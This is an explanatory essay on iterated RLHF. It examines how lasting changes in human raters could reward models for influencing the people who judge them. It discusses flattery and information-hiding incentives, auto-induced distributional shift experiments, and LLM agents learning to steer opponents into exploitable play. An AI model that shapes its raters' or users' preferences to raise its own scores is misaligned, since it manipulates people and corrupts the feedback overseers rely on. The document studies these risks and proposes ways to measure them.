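# Persistent Rater State in Repeated RLHF: Where It Carries Over and How Strongly It Could Select for Influence

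## How repeated feedback training works and what can carry over

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. Someone reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. A second model learns to predict these choices, and the developer then adjusts the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the method as one part of a longer training process, which also includes reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics. Feedback from AI systems has replaced some of the human judgments, though Lambert says the leading companies still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

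Developers usually collect judgments, train the model, collect more judgments on the improved model, and train again. The same people may judge from one month to the next, reading many of the model's answers along the way. If that reading changes what they like or expect, the model has helped shape the standard that later versions have to meet. Persistent rater state consists of the changes in raters that last. A rater here is anyone whose judgment or behaviour becomes a training signal, whether a paid annotator or a user who clicks a thumbs-up.

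### One round of training

Researchers call the language model in training the policy because it is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. The developer draws two responses, A and B, from the policy for the same prompt *x*, and a rater marks the better one. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes an early version of this at OpenAI. About 40 contractors ranked four to nine responses at a time, which yielded many pairs per prompt.

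The developer next fits a reward model, a neural network that takes in a prompt and a response and returns a single number. The usual way of tying these numbers to the raters' choices is the Bradley–Terry formula, a standard model of paired comparisons:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here *r(x, A)* is the score of response A, and the left-hand side is the probability that a rater prefers A to B. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. If A scores one point higher, it is preferred about 73% of the time, and if it scores two points higher, about 88%. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to every score changes nothing. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. To do this, the developer minimises −log σ(*r*(*x*,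 chosen) − *r*(*x*, rejected)), averaged over the stored pairs.

A reward model's scores predict the preferences of particular people. Ouyang and colleagues split their raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by raters in the training groups and 69.6% of those made by raters in the group left out. The gap is small, so these raters had similar preferences, at least while they were labelling.

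In the last step the developer trains the policy on the reward model's scores. No human reads the responses at this stage, which OpenAI ran on 31,000 prompts without labels. The quantity to maximise is the score minus a penalty:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

The fraction is the probability of response *y* under the policy in training, π, divided by its probability under the starting policy, π₀. If training has made a response ten times more likely, the penalty subtracts 2.3β points. This keeps the policy near its starting point, where the reward model's predictions are most reliable. The penalty can be very weak. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set β to 0.001 for an early Anthropic assistant and thought the penalty might be unnecessary.

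An episode is the stretch of interaction over which one training update assigns credit, and in standard RLHF it is very short. Lambert counts one prompt and one completion as a complete episode, and notes that the completion does not determine the next prompt. Some developers instead treat a whole conversation as one episode. The update accounts for how a response affects raters before they choose, but not for how it affects them after the episode ends. A flattering answer can therefore win the comparison it appears in. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, argue that RLHF may push a model to win annotators over by flattery or by hiding information. That is a serious problem, but it does not require any effect on the rater to last beyond the episode.

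### How the rounds repeat

A trained policy produces responses unlike the ones the reward model learned from, so the scores become less trustworthy just where training has taken the policy. The usual remedy is to collect fresh comparisons on the new policy and start again. A round is one such cycle of collecting ratings, retraining the reward model and retraining the policy. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, set the procedure out as an algorithm. In round *k*:

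1. The policy from round *k* − 1 produces two responses to each prompt.
2. A judge marks the preferred response in each pair.
3. The developer combines the new labels with the old ones. The options are to use only the newest, to keep everything, or to draw a sample from every round.
4. A new reward model, which starts from the same checkpoint each time, learns from the combined labels. The developer can use it alone or combine it with its predecessors.
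5. The developer picks a starting point for the policy (the original model, the latest policy or a blend) and trains it on the resulting scores.

In each of steps 3 to 5, the developer can decide how much of the past to keep. The experiment departs from practice in step 2, where Wolf and colleagues used a large, fixed reward model as the judge instead of people. That was reasonable for testing whether repeated rounds stop a policy from exploiting errors in its reward model (they reduce the exploitation but don't eliminate it). But the fixed judge is the same in round four as in round one, whereas human judges would have read three rounds of output by then.

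Real pipelines repeat this cycle many times. Bai and colleagues updated their models roughly weekly for about five weeks and mixed each new batch of comparisons with the existing data. Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) reports 14 weekly batches and more than a million comparisons, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds, each with new annotations. By 2026, according to Lambert, leading models go through many rounds, though their developers no longer publish the full details.

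### What a rater brings to the next round

Rater state is whatever in a rater affects their ratings and may change with what they see: expectations, beliefs, tastes, trust, habits. Carroll and colleagues work with nearly the same notion under the name "cognitive state". Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, write it into the Bradley–Terry formula by letting the scores depend on a state *s*:

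$$P_s(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A \mid s) - r(x,B \mid s)\big)$$

The training data do not normally record *s*, so the reward model learns from choices that people made in a mix of states. If those states vary at random around a stable preference, more labels will average out the variation, but they won't remove a lasting shift in one direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk are concerned with stress from distressing material, and they acknowledge that direct evidence of such shifts among preference raters is lacking. The algebra is the same for any cause, including long exposure to the model itself.

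Suppose that a rater, Ruth, compares answers to household questions for several hours a week. One prompt asks whether it is safe to refreeze chicken that has thawed in the fridge. Response A is a plain yes, and Response B gives the same advice but adds that it is not certain. At the start of round one, Ruth has no view on caveats and picks each kind of answer about half the time. Over the following weeks, she reads several hundred answers from the policy, which are mostly confident and mostly correct. By round two, she takes a caveat as a sign that the model does not know, and she picks the confident answer six times in ten, even though the two answers have not changed. For a reward model that fits her labels exactly, the confident answer's lead rises from zero to log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points. The policy in round two can gain those points by leaving out the caveat.

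Ruth is invented, but real raters have shown the same taste. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) examined existing preference datasets and found that human raters marked down hedged wording and chose plain statements slightly more often than emphatic ones. A reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Because these data are a snapshot, they cannot show whether the raters already had this taste or acquired it while rating, and only the second would be carry-over. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also warns that a labeller may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong, but that warning does not establish where the habit came from either.

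There is little evidence from practice that raters learn such things from the model. The closest these early reports come is an aside by Bai and colleagues, who found that the scores of several models were closer together in one test than in an earlier one. They attribute this mainly to a change in how they sampled responses, but also mention possible changes in the pool of workers or in "crowdworker expectations", since the workers had by then dealt mostly with better models. Lambert lists the effect of repetitive labelling on a person's preferences as an open question in the field.

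A more basic doubt is whether raters have a settled preference to report. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that they often don't, and instead construct one on the spot from cues in the task. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators from the data, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Judgments this unstable are presumably easy to change, but the changes may not last, and a preference constructed during a task could be gone within hours.

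### Where an effect can persist

A channel is a route by which an output in one episode can affect ratings or training in a later one. The effect has to persist somewhere between the two episodes, and there are five places where it could.

Ruth's state of mind can affect later training only if she rates again. Bai and colleagues selected a group of crowdworkers early on and kept working with them throughout the project.

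A rater can return unchanged, and what one rater learned can reach others even if that rater doesn't return. OpenAI answered its raters' questions in a shared chat room, and Anthropic invited its selected workers to a Slack channel. A newcomer who never saw an answer from round one could pick up a rule of thumb about caveats there.

A rater may forget her choices or resign, but her stored labels can keep affecting training for as long as the developer uses them. For Llama 3, Meta trained each round's reward model on all the preference data available at the time, but used only the latest batches for direct preference optimisation, a method that trains the policy directly on comparisons, without a reward model.

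The reward model turns a limited number of labels into a general rule. Once it has learned Ruth's taste, that taste can affect how it scores responses to prompts she never saw, and the effect lasts until the developer replaces the model. Averaging new reward models with old ones, an option that Wolf and colleagues include, would prolong the effect.

Finally, many deployed products ask their users to choose between two responses or to give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Lambert notes that whether this feedback trains future models or only serves to evaluate them depends on the application. Someone who uses the same assistant every day for a year arguably has more opportunity to adapt to it than a contractor on a six-week project, and they bring the habits they acquired to the next version.

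Like training, the choice of which model to launch can reward effects that persist. Companies compare whole models, for instance in a test on users, and launch the one that does better. This comparison is an outer loop, meaning a process outside the training run that keeps or discards whole models. A user test can last long enough for people to adapt to the model they are using. The launch decision may then reward an effect that appeared far too late for any single-response episode to capture.

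### Drift and selection for influence

Drift is a change in labels over time caused by a change in rater state, whether or not any policy benefits. Selection for influence means training or choosing a policy because its own earlier effect on raters raised its later score. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) use "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change that a learning system causes in its own input data. They draw a similar distinction between a shift that happens as a side effect and one that a system learns to cause because doing so increases its reward.

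Labels can change without any drift in the raters. Over the 14 batches for Llama 2, the share of pairs that raters marked as nearly equal rose sharply. Meta's explanation is that the models had improved and the choice between two good responses had become harder, which would have produced the same trend even if the raters had not changed.

Ruth's story is an example of drift. The update in round one rewarded each response with the score it received at the time, before she had changed, so the answers that changed her got no extra credit for doing so. In round two, confident answers do score higher, but they would score just as high if they came from a competitor's model that Ruth had never used. Training rewards confidence, but it gives no extra credit for having taught Ruth to like it. Drift can still do damage, because a more confident policy may strengthen her expectation of confidence,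 which then makes the next policy more confident still. Retraining the reward model may not help either. Carroll and colleagues point out that a person whom a system has already changed may express the changed preference again.

A launch test can select for models that cause the same change. Suppose a company gives version A to one group of users and version B to another for a month, then keeps whichever has the higher ratings in the final week. A's users have grown used to its confident answers and now rate them highly, while B's users have not changed. If A wins for that reason, the company has selected it for its effect on its users. A company that runs this test for every release will tend to keep models that change their users in ways that raise ratings, even if nobody at the company intends this and no model has that aim.

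Fresh raters and better measurement may be enough to deal with drift. Selection for influence is a more serious possibility, because it would favour models for their ability to change the people who judge them. For each of the five places, and for launch decisions, the main question is whether the later effect ever counts in favour of the policy that caused it.

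## Four conditions a channel must meet to reward influence

A model's effect on its raters can count in its favour later only if a channel meets four conditions:

1. The policy's outputs change rater state.
2. The change lasts until a later rating.
3. That rating reaches training or a launch decision.
4. The gain goes to the policy that caused the change, and not equally to its rivals.

A channel that meets the first three produces drift. Selection for influence requires the fourth as well.

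Any of the four conditions can fail on its own. An answer about train times probably doesn't change the reader's tastes. A contractor may have forgotten Friday's answers by Monday. A user may acquire a lasting taste for confident answers from a product whose developer never trains on user feedback. On the first condition, *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) argues that a system whose outputs have little effect on people will probably have no incentive to change them, even if its training directly optimises their feedback. It also argues that incentives depend on the whole training setup, not just the objective, so two companies with the same objective could differ on the fourth condition.

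That condition involves a comparison. Suppose policy A has changed the raters, and B is a rival that the developer could keep instead. Let *G*(A) be the amount that this change adds to A's later score, and *G*(B) the amount that it adds to B's. A's advantage from having influenced the raters is then

$$G(A) - G(B)$$

If A has taught the raters to like confident answers and B's answers are just as confident, the difference is zero because B benefits from A's influence as much as A does. If B's answers are cautious, A has the advantage. Ruth's case had no such rival because the update in round two chose among small variations on a single policy, none of which had changed her more than the others had.

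### Incentives that training can hide

The idea behind the fourth condition comes from Krueger and colleagues, who ask when a learning system will exploit the shifts it causes in its own data. They call an incentive for some behaviour *present* if the behaviour would improve performance. The incentive is *revealed* to a learner if that learner, given enough capacity and training, would pick up the behaviour more often than chance, and *hidden* otherwise. A learner *pursues* the incentive if it behaves that way. It may fail to pursue a revealed incentive because it has too little data or finds an easier way to improve.

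Suppose a news service scores its recommender on how well it predicts clicks. Driving away readers whose clicks are harder to predict would raise its accuracy, so an incentive to do so is present. That incentive stays hidden if updates don't account for how the last recommendation affected the audience. But a change to the training method can reveal it, even if the performance measure stays the same. Roughly speaking, the first three conditions can create an incentive to influence raters, and the fourth determines whether training reveals it.

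Krueger and colleagues don't consider auto-induced distributional shift bad in itself. A collision warning that works changes how people drive, as intended, and so changes the data on collisions. They also don't want systems to have an incentive to keep people's preferences fixed, since good arguments and evidence should be able to change them. They would prefer training that doesn't reward a system for causing the shift.

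### Two unit tests

To find out which training methods reveal such incentives, they built two environments simple enough that a learner would almost certainly pursue any incentive revealed to it. A learner fails the test if it gives up performance now to put itself in a better position later.

In the supervised test, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers without any input. Both numbers average zero and the penalty is the squared error, so the best prediction for each at any one step is zero. The second number always has a variance of 1. The first has a variance of σ² in one state of the environment and is exactly zero in the other. If the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be zero at the next step. Raising that prediction from 0 to just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected error now and removes σ² from the expected error at the next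 step. A learner that minimises only its current error should leave the prediction at zero.

The reinforcement learning test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own past self. Cooperating costs half a point now and adds a full point to the next reward:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

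Defecting always gives a higher reward at the current step, but an agent that always defects gets −1/2 per step, while one that always cooperates gets 0. Cooperation here represents investing in a future state of the world, so an agent that cooperates most of the time fails, even though cooperation sounds like the good outcome.

Krueger and colleagues first tried ordinary learners. For the dilemma they used REINFORCE, a basic method that makes an action more likely when a high reward follows it, and set it to count only the immediate reward. *MONA* (2025) calls this kind of training myopic because it leaves out the future value of current actions. The ordinary learners passed both tests nearly every time. *Scheming AIs* (2023) tentatively attributes this to each update strengthening whatever did well from the agent's current position, but not the earlier behaviour that put the agent there.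 Standard RLHF is myopic in the same way because each episode is a single response.

They then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth. It also randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. Each learner was still myopic, and performance was still measured at the last step of the interval, but many learners now failed both tests. Failures were more common in larger populations, which are more likely to contain an unusually cooperative learner to copy. They were also more common with shorter intervals, because selection happens more often.

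### A longer horizon, or a correlation with the past

Krueger and colleagues found two ways the added layer could reward earlier behaviour. One is to assign credit over a longer period. They replaced population-based training with an outer layer of REINFORCE that maximised the sum of the last *T* rewards. Agents learned to cooperate only when *T* was greater than 1. A sum of two or more rewards can include both the immediate loss from cooperating and the later gain.

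The change is in what *Scheming AIs* calls the *incentivized* episode, the period over which training actually puts pressure on the model. This can differ from what a developer calls an episode, which may be any natural unit, such as one chat with a user. In one of the paper's examples, a thousand agents play 100 games of StarCraft each, and the developer keeps whichever does best in the last game. An agent that could sacrifice early games to do better in the last one would have an advantage, even though its own updates treat each game separately.

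A longer horizon cannot fully explain the cooperation, because population-based training led to it even when selection took place after every step. The other mechanism is a correlation between a policy and the state it left behind. An agent that is cooperating now was probably cooperating on the previous step, so it is probably receiving the bonus for that earlier cooperation.

The appendix illustrates this with five agents that all cooperate and each earn 0. One of them switches to defecting and earns 1/2, so selection copies it over another agent. At the next step the original defector earns −1/2, because its previous move was a defection. The copy replaced an agent whose last move was cooperative, so it earns 1/2 once and then −1/2. Both defectors now earn less than the remaining cooperators, and selection starts to replace them. Cooperation survives even though each selection decision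 depends on the reward from a single move.

To isolate the correlation, Krueger and colleagues dropped selection and used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the reward for each action. Their agent chose the action with the higher estimate, except for one time in ten, when it chose at random. Again, only the immediate reward counted. If the previous move were equally likely to be cooperation or defection, defecting would earn 0 on average and cooperating would earn −1/2. But an agent tends to repeat its moves, so most of its defections follow defections and earn −1/2, while most of its cooperative moves follow cooperative moves and earn 0. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating about 80 to 90% of the time, and its two estimates were nearly equal.

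This result is fragile. In a larger set of 30 runs, only ten ended in cooperation, even though all 30 began with a cooperative state and an agent that had an invented memory of a bad result from defecting. Without such a start, the agents always learned to defect. The cooperative runs stayed cooperative when extended to 50,000 steps. The experiment therefore shows that the correlation can be enough, but not that it usually is.

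The correlation matters for repeated RLHF because it can occur even when tests are short. If users have had months to get used to a model before launch, a test that counts only one rating from each user can still favour the model that changed its users most.

### The news recommender

Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news service with ten types of reader and ten types of article. At each step the simulation draws a reader, the recommender chooses an article for the top position, and the reader clicks on an article. Readers of that type then become more interested in the kind of article shown, since repetition tends to make claims seem more plausible. They also visit more or less often, depending on how much the top article interested them. The recommender can therefore change both what readers like and which readers come back. A pool of raters could likewise change because their tastes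 shift or because some of them leave.

The experimenters trained 20 recommenders at a time and repeated the experiment 20 times, with and without selection for accuracy every ten steps. With selection, accuracy improved sooner, readers' interests changed faster and further, and the mix of readers changed faster. After a few hundred steps, one type of reader usually dominated. Some change is built into the simulation, so the finding is only that selection increased it.

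That increase appeared only among recommenders above 60% accuracy. At lower accuracies, the groups under selection caused less change than the others. Krueger and colleagues suggest that only fairly strong learners can take advantage of an incentive that selection reveals. If that holds more generally, tests on weak models will understate the problem. But accuracy partly results from the shift, because a uniform audience is easier to predict, so the comparison does not cleanly separate skill from influence. The recommender was also a small network with one hidden layer, and the results depended on the mix of readers starting out fairly even and changing faster than readers' interests.

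### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping as a remedy. They run several copies of the environment and move each learner to a different copy at every step. A learner that cooperates still creates a better state, but the next learner to arrive gets the benefit. The fourth condition therefore fails, even though the first three can still hold.

In the unit tests, context swapping reduced failures to nearly the level of ordinary learners and stopped Q-learning from settling on cooperation. However, in a population of ten with selection after every step, agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. In the recommender, context swapping combined with selection made no significant difference to the speed or extent of the shift, and without selection it mainly made learning harder. The proposed explanation is that the copies diverge, and once two audiences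 have different interests, the best recommendation for one is wrong for the other. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) interprets the method as drawing the environment's state from a fixed pool of diverging counterfactual worlds.

The equivalent for language models would be to rotate raters among the candidate models, so that no model is judged mainly by people it has already affected. This would not prevent drift, since the raters would still change. It could also have the same problem as the recommender if people who are used to different models came to want different things.

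There appears to be no published replication of the unit tests on language models. *Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test*, by one of the original authors, proposes two ways to run one but reports no results. (HI-ADS stands for hidden incentives for auto-induced distributional shift.) A tester could explain the dilemma in a prompt or fine-tune the model on it with myopic reinforcement learning. The author prefers fine-tuning because the answer to a prompt might depend on the wording. With either method, a model that cooperates may only be imitating the far-sighted people and characters in its training text. The original tests avoid this problem because they examine learning algorithms that start from scratch.

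### Agents that learn to steer another learner

More recent experiments on opponent shaping deal with a closely related problem. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) defines shaping as acting to manipulate how another player learns, and therefore its later behavior. The other player corresponds to the rater, since it changes in response to what it encounters and carries that change into the next episode.

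An early method, Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), needed a model of the opponent's learning rule and anticipated only its next few updates. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) removed both restrictions. In its version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player scores −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector scores 0 and the cooperator −3. The opponent is a naive learner: after each episode, it adjusts its strategy to do better against the one it just faced, as if that one were fixed. The shaping agent picks a new strategy for every episode, and training maximises its total reward over 100 episodes.

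Two naive learners averaged −1.98 each, which is close to constant defection. The shaping agent averaged −0.51 against a naive learner, which averaged −2.14. It copied the opponent's previous move until the opponent became cooperative, then alternated between extortion and plain defection. The naive learner would have done better by always defecting, but its updates kept lagging behind these switches. LOLA averaged only −1.30 against the same opponent, despite having a perfect model of how it learned. Lu and colleagues suspect that LOLA's short horizon is the cause.

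In these simple games the shaping agent could read its opponent's current strategy, which no language model can do with a rater. In a larger coin-collecting game, however, it had only the record of past play and still scored 44 to its opponent's −25.

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) repeated the exercise with a small open language model, Gemma 2, on both sides. Each trial had five episodes of 20 rounds. The opponent updated after every episode, while the shaper updated once, at the end of the trial, on its total reward. In the prisoner's dilemma, two ordinary learners settled into mutual defection, but the shaper learned to steer its opponent into exploitable play. It did the same in two other competitive games. In two cooperative games it steered the opponent towards outcomes better for both, so shaping need not be harmful.

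All four conditions hold in these experiments because the researchers designed them that way. The opponent changes, the change lasts, it affects later rewards that count, and the shaper that caused it collects those rewards. Standard RLHF does not meet the last condition, because an episode ends before the rater's later judgments arrive. The experiments are good evidence that language models can learn to steer a learner when training gives credit across the learner's updates. They are weaker evidence about steering people, who do not adjust by a fixed rule after every 20 rounds.

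### When influence is worth its cost

Influence may also lose a system more reward than it gains. Carroll and colleagues analyse this trade-off with the example of Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories but would come to like them if a system kept showing them to him. The first one gives the system a reward of −100, and each later one gives +100 because Bob has changed by then. The total reward is −100 after one step, zero after two, and positive from the third step on.

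They prove a more general result for a simplified setting in which a person can change only once, irreversibly and predictably. If the system can earn a higher average reward after the change than it ever could without it, then influencing the person is optimal over a long enough horizon. But a longer horizon does not always favour influence. In one of their constructed examples, influence is worthwhile only at horizons of 6 to 15 steps. Clickbait brings immediate reward but loses users' trust later, and YouTube experimented with longer horizons partly to discourage it. The strength of the incentive therefore depends not only on the length of an episode but also on how quickly raters change and how long the benefit lasts.

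Carroll and colleagues define an incentive for influence more broadly than the fourth condition does. Under their definition, an objective gives such an incentive if every optimal policy makes a person's preferences change differently than they would have if the system had done nothing, even by accident. They give the example of an objective that rewards only randomness. The best policy acts at random and might well change people's preferences. If it did, the objective would give an incentive for influence in their sense, but it would not select for influence, because the change would not raise the policy's score.

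Carroll and colleagues also explain how repeated retraining can lengthen the horizon of a system that seems myopic. Around 2016, YouTube recommended videos based on how much longer it predicted the viewer's session would last. Each choice was myopic because the system took the video with the highest prediction. But the length of a session depends on what the viewer does after that video, including how they respond to later recommendations. Retraining on new sessions updates the predictions to include the effects of the latest policy, and those predictions determine the next policy. If the predictions are accurate enough, this cycle converges on the same policy as full long-term reinforcement learning. Carroll and colleagues caution that accurate predictions are hard to get, that audiences change for other reasons, and that real recommenders also filter and reorder what they show.

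A rating given immediately after a response can't capture the response's later effects on the user. But if a developer trained on a later measure, such as whether the user returns the following week, training could reward individual responses for their lasting influence.

### Why the form of feedback matters

Raters can become more generous towards everything, or they can come to prefer answers with a particular feature. Paired comparisons react to these two changes very differently. Suppose response A scores 0.4 points above response B, so that the Bradley–Terry formula gives A a 60% chance of winning. If the rater becomes more generous and both scores rise by 0.5, the increase cancels:

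$$\sigma\big((r_A + 0.5) - (r_B + 0.5)\big) = \sigma(0.4) \approx 0.60$$

If the rater instead comes to like a feature that only A has, and that feature is now worth 0.5 points, the gap grows:

$$\sigma(0.4 + 0.5) = \sigma(0.9) \approx 0.71$$

A thumbs-up rates only one response, so a general shift does not cancel out as it would in a comparison of two responses. Suppose response A has a 12% chance of a thumbs-up. Its log-odds, the natural logarithm of that chance divided by the chance of no thumbs-up, are then about −2. A general shift of 0.5 raises the log-odds to −1.5 and the chance to 18%, so the same response gets about 50% more thumbs-ups.

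| Change in the rater | Chance that A beats B | Chance of a thumbs-up for A |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 12% |
| 0.5 more generous towards everything | 60% | 18% |
| 0.5 in favour of a feature that only A has | 71% | 18% |

An example from Carroll and colleagues has the same structure. A person in their normal state values being left alone at 5 points and being influenced at 0. Once influenced, they value the same two actions at 25 and 20. In both states, they rate being left alone 5 points higher. A system that maximises the total of these ratings will still influence them at every step except the last, to keep them in the state where both actions score higher. Paired comparisons of the two actions would show the same preference for being left alone in both states.

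More thumbs-ups alone do not satisfy the fourth condition. If the same people rate two competing models, and one has made them more generous, both models benefit. If each model has its own users, as in many launch tests, only the model that made its users more generous benefits.

A general shift cancels out in a comparison, but a change in raters' taste for a feature cancels out only if both models have that feature. If A comes from the model that taught raters to like the feature, and B comes from a rival without it, the first model benefits from the rise from 60% to 71%.

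Thumbs-ups also allow the kind of correlation that kept the Q-learning agents cooperating. Suppose users like confident and cautious answers equally but become more generous between rounds, so that every answer has a 12% chance of a thumbs-up in round one and an 18% chance in round two. The rounds are the same size, but confident answers make up a fifth of the responses in round one and four fifths in round two. Over both rounds, confident answers get a thumbs-up about 17% of the time and cautious ones about 13%. A reward model trained on the combined labels, with no record of the round, would learn to favour confidence even though no user does. This would happen whether the confident answers made users more generous or just became more common when something else did, such as a redesign of the app. Comparisons avoid this error because one rater judges both responses in a pair at the same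 time.

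## Finding out how often the same raters return

A paid rater can carry an effect from one round into the next only by working in both. Developers can check which raters did so from records that they or their vendors almost certainly keep for paying them. These records cannot show whether any rater's taste has changed, but they can give an upper bound on how many of the next round's labels such a change could affect, which is the number that returning raters produced.

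### What to calculate from the records

The records need one row per label, with an identifier for the rater, the date, the round, and the model behind each response. Let *n*ᵢ,ₖ be the number of labels that rater *i* gives in round *k*, and let *E*ₖ be the set of people who rated in any earlier round. The return share is the fraction of the round's labels that come from those people:

$$R_k = \frac{\sum_{i \in E_k} n_{i,k}}{\sum_i n_{i,k}}$$

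The newcomers' share is 1 − *R*ₖ. Both are fractions of the labels, because a headcount can mislead. If five of a round's ten raters are new, but the five veterans work full time and give 900 of the 1,000 labels, the newcomers' share is only 10%, even though they are half the raters.

A separate quantity is concentration, the chance that two labels drawn at random come from the same person. If *p*ᵢ is rater *i*'s share of all labels, this chance is

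$$C = \sum_i p_i^2$$

If 40 people provide equal shares of the labels, *C* is 2.5%. One person's change of taste has little effect in a large, even pool and more in a small one. But a large pool can also be stable. If 10,000 people provide equal shares and all return, *C* is 0.01% but the return share is 100%.

Returning raters also differ in how much they have seen and how recently. If Ruth had read 2,000 of the policy's responses by yesterday and a colleague had read 50 last spring, both would count as returning. For each label, an analyst should record how many of the policy's responses the rater had already read and how many days had passed since the rater last read one. Nobody knows how long a change in a rater's taste lasts, so it is safer to report the full distribution of these gaps than to pick a cut-off.

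### Anthropic's core crowdworkers

The best-documented pool is still the one Bai and colleagues used in 2022. They recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and found that roughly 20 workers had produced about 80% of the data. They reviewed these workers for the sophistication and variety of their conversations, but did not check their choices between responses. They chose the "select" workers from this group, invited them to Slack and kept them on throughout the project, so the lasting core may have been smaller than 20. They also hired freelancers on Upwork and did not keep the pool fixed.

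If each of the 20 workers gave 4% of the labels, two random labels would come from the same core worker 3.2% of the time (20 × 0.04²). That is a minimum, because any uneven split raises it. If one worker gave 23% and the other 19 gave 3% each, the figure would be 7%.

The online phase, in which workers rated a succession of RLHF models, produced 22,000 comparisons in about five weeks. Bai and colleagues do not break down that phase by worker, but suppose the same 20 people again gave 80% of the comparisons. Each would then have made about 880 comparisons, or 176 a week, and seen about 1,760 responses. If they also gave 80% of the roughly 140,000 comparisons from the earlier phases, each had already made around 5,600 before the online phase began, and the return share would have been at least 80%.

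The true figures could be higher or lower, depending on how much of the work later hires did. Bai and colleagues expect that worker quality improved over the project, which they say complicates judging whether the online training worked. They also suspect that experienced workers held more esoteric conversations, because the researchers discouraged repetition. A pool of experienced workers may therefore change the prompts as well as the labels.

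### What other developers have disclosed

Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, surveyed the public documents on six families of models from five companies. One of the survey's questions was how each company chose and prepared its raters, and how many it had. The answers become thinner with time:

| Models | Number of raters | Selection | Return between rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | About 40 | Screening test | No figure |
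| Anthropic's early assistant (2022) | About 20 gave 80% of the data | Spot checks of writing | Core group kept on, no figure |
| Llama 2 (2023) | No figure | Tests, perhaps only for people who wrote example answers | No figure |
| Llama 3 and 4 | No figure | No information | No figure |
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | No figure | No information | No figure |
| Claude 3 and 4 | No figure | Left to "data work platforms" | No figure |

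For InstructGPT, we can roughly estimate how many responses each contractor ranked. Ouyang and colleagues had rankings for 33,000 prompts, or 825 per contractor on average. Each prompt had at least four responses, so the average contractor ranked at least 3,300. But most of these responses came from models that had only imitated written examples, so the contractors had seen relatively little of the RLHF policies.

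Even that is not possible for Llama 2, because Meta has not published the size of its rater pool. Chalkidis puts the total at about 1.4 million comparisons. A pool of 100 people would have averaged 14,000 each, and a pool of 10,000 would have averaged 140, so each rater could have read an enormous amount of the model's output or fairly little.

A newer Meta paper, *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), describes 15 generations of models for the company's social chatbots, built between January 2024 and September 2025 with the preferences of trained annotators as the main reward. That is ample time for people to get used to a model's style. The paper describes the annotation tasks but not how many people did them or how long they stayed. No leading developer appears to have published a return share for any recent model.

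### Layoffs, platforms and people who move between them

Press reports from 2025 and 2026 give some idea of turnover, although they count jobs rather than labels. xAI employs its raters directly and calls them tutors. In September 2025 it laid off at least 500 of about 1,500, according to Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees*. The cuts fell on generalists, while the company planned to increase its specialist tutors tenfold, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk's xAI Lays Off Hundreds of Data Annotators*. By June 2026 the team included hundreds of experts in subjects from finance to science, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026). The layoff removed about a third of the tutors at once, but about 1,000 stayed and could go on rating.

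Google relies on contract raters. In 2023 it began building a team of "super raters" with advanced degrees, and more than 200 contract raters lost their jobs in 2025, according to Goreja's *Over 200 Google AI raters laid off*. Someone who joined at the start could have been rating for about two years by the time of the layoffs.

OpenAI's contractors are far more numerous. Drawing on internal documents, *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) found that hundreds of them rate and critique ChatGPT's replies in real conversations. According to a document behind *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), some OpenAI projects have more than 10,000 contractors. Some of them work through Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to produce training data. Neither figure shows how many contractors stay from one month to the next.

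Projects can be very short. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese report on people who train AI, describes a writer it calls Katya, who joined a Mercor project that stopped after two days. Mercor cancelled it soon afterwards and a few days later offered her another, judging a chatbot's conversations with users. Managers on the first project referred to the company behind it only as "the client". If each project issues new identifiers, Katya would count as a newcomer in the second, even if both served the same developer. To find people like her, a developer would need its vendors to match accounts across projects.

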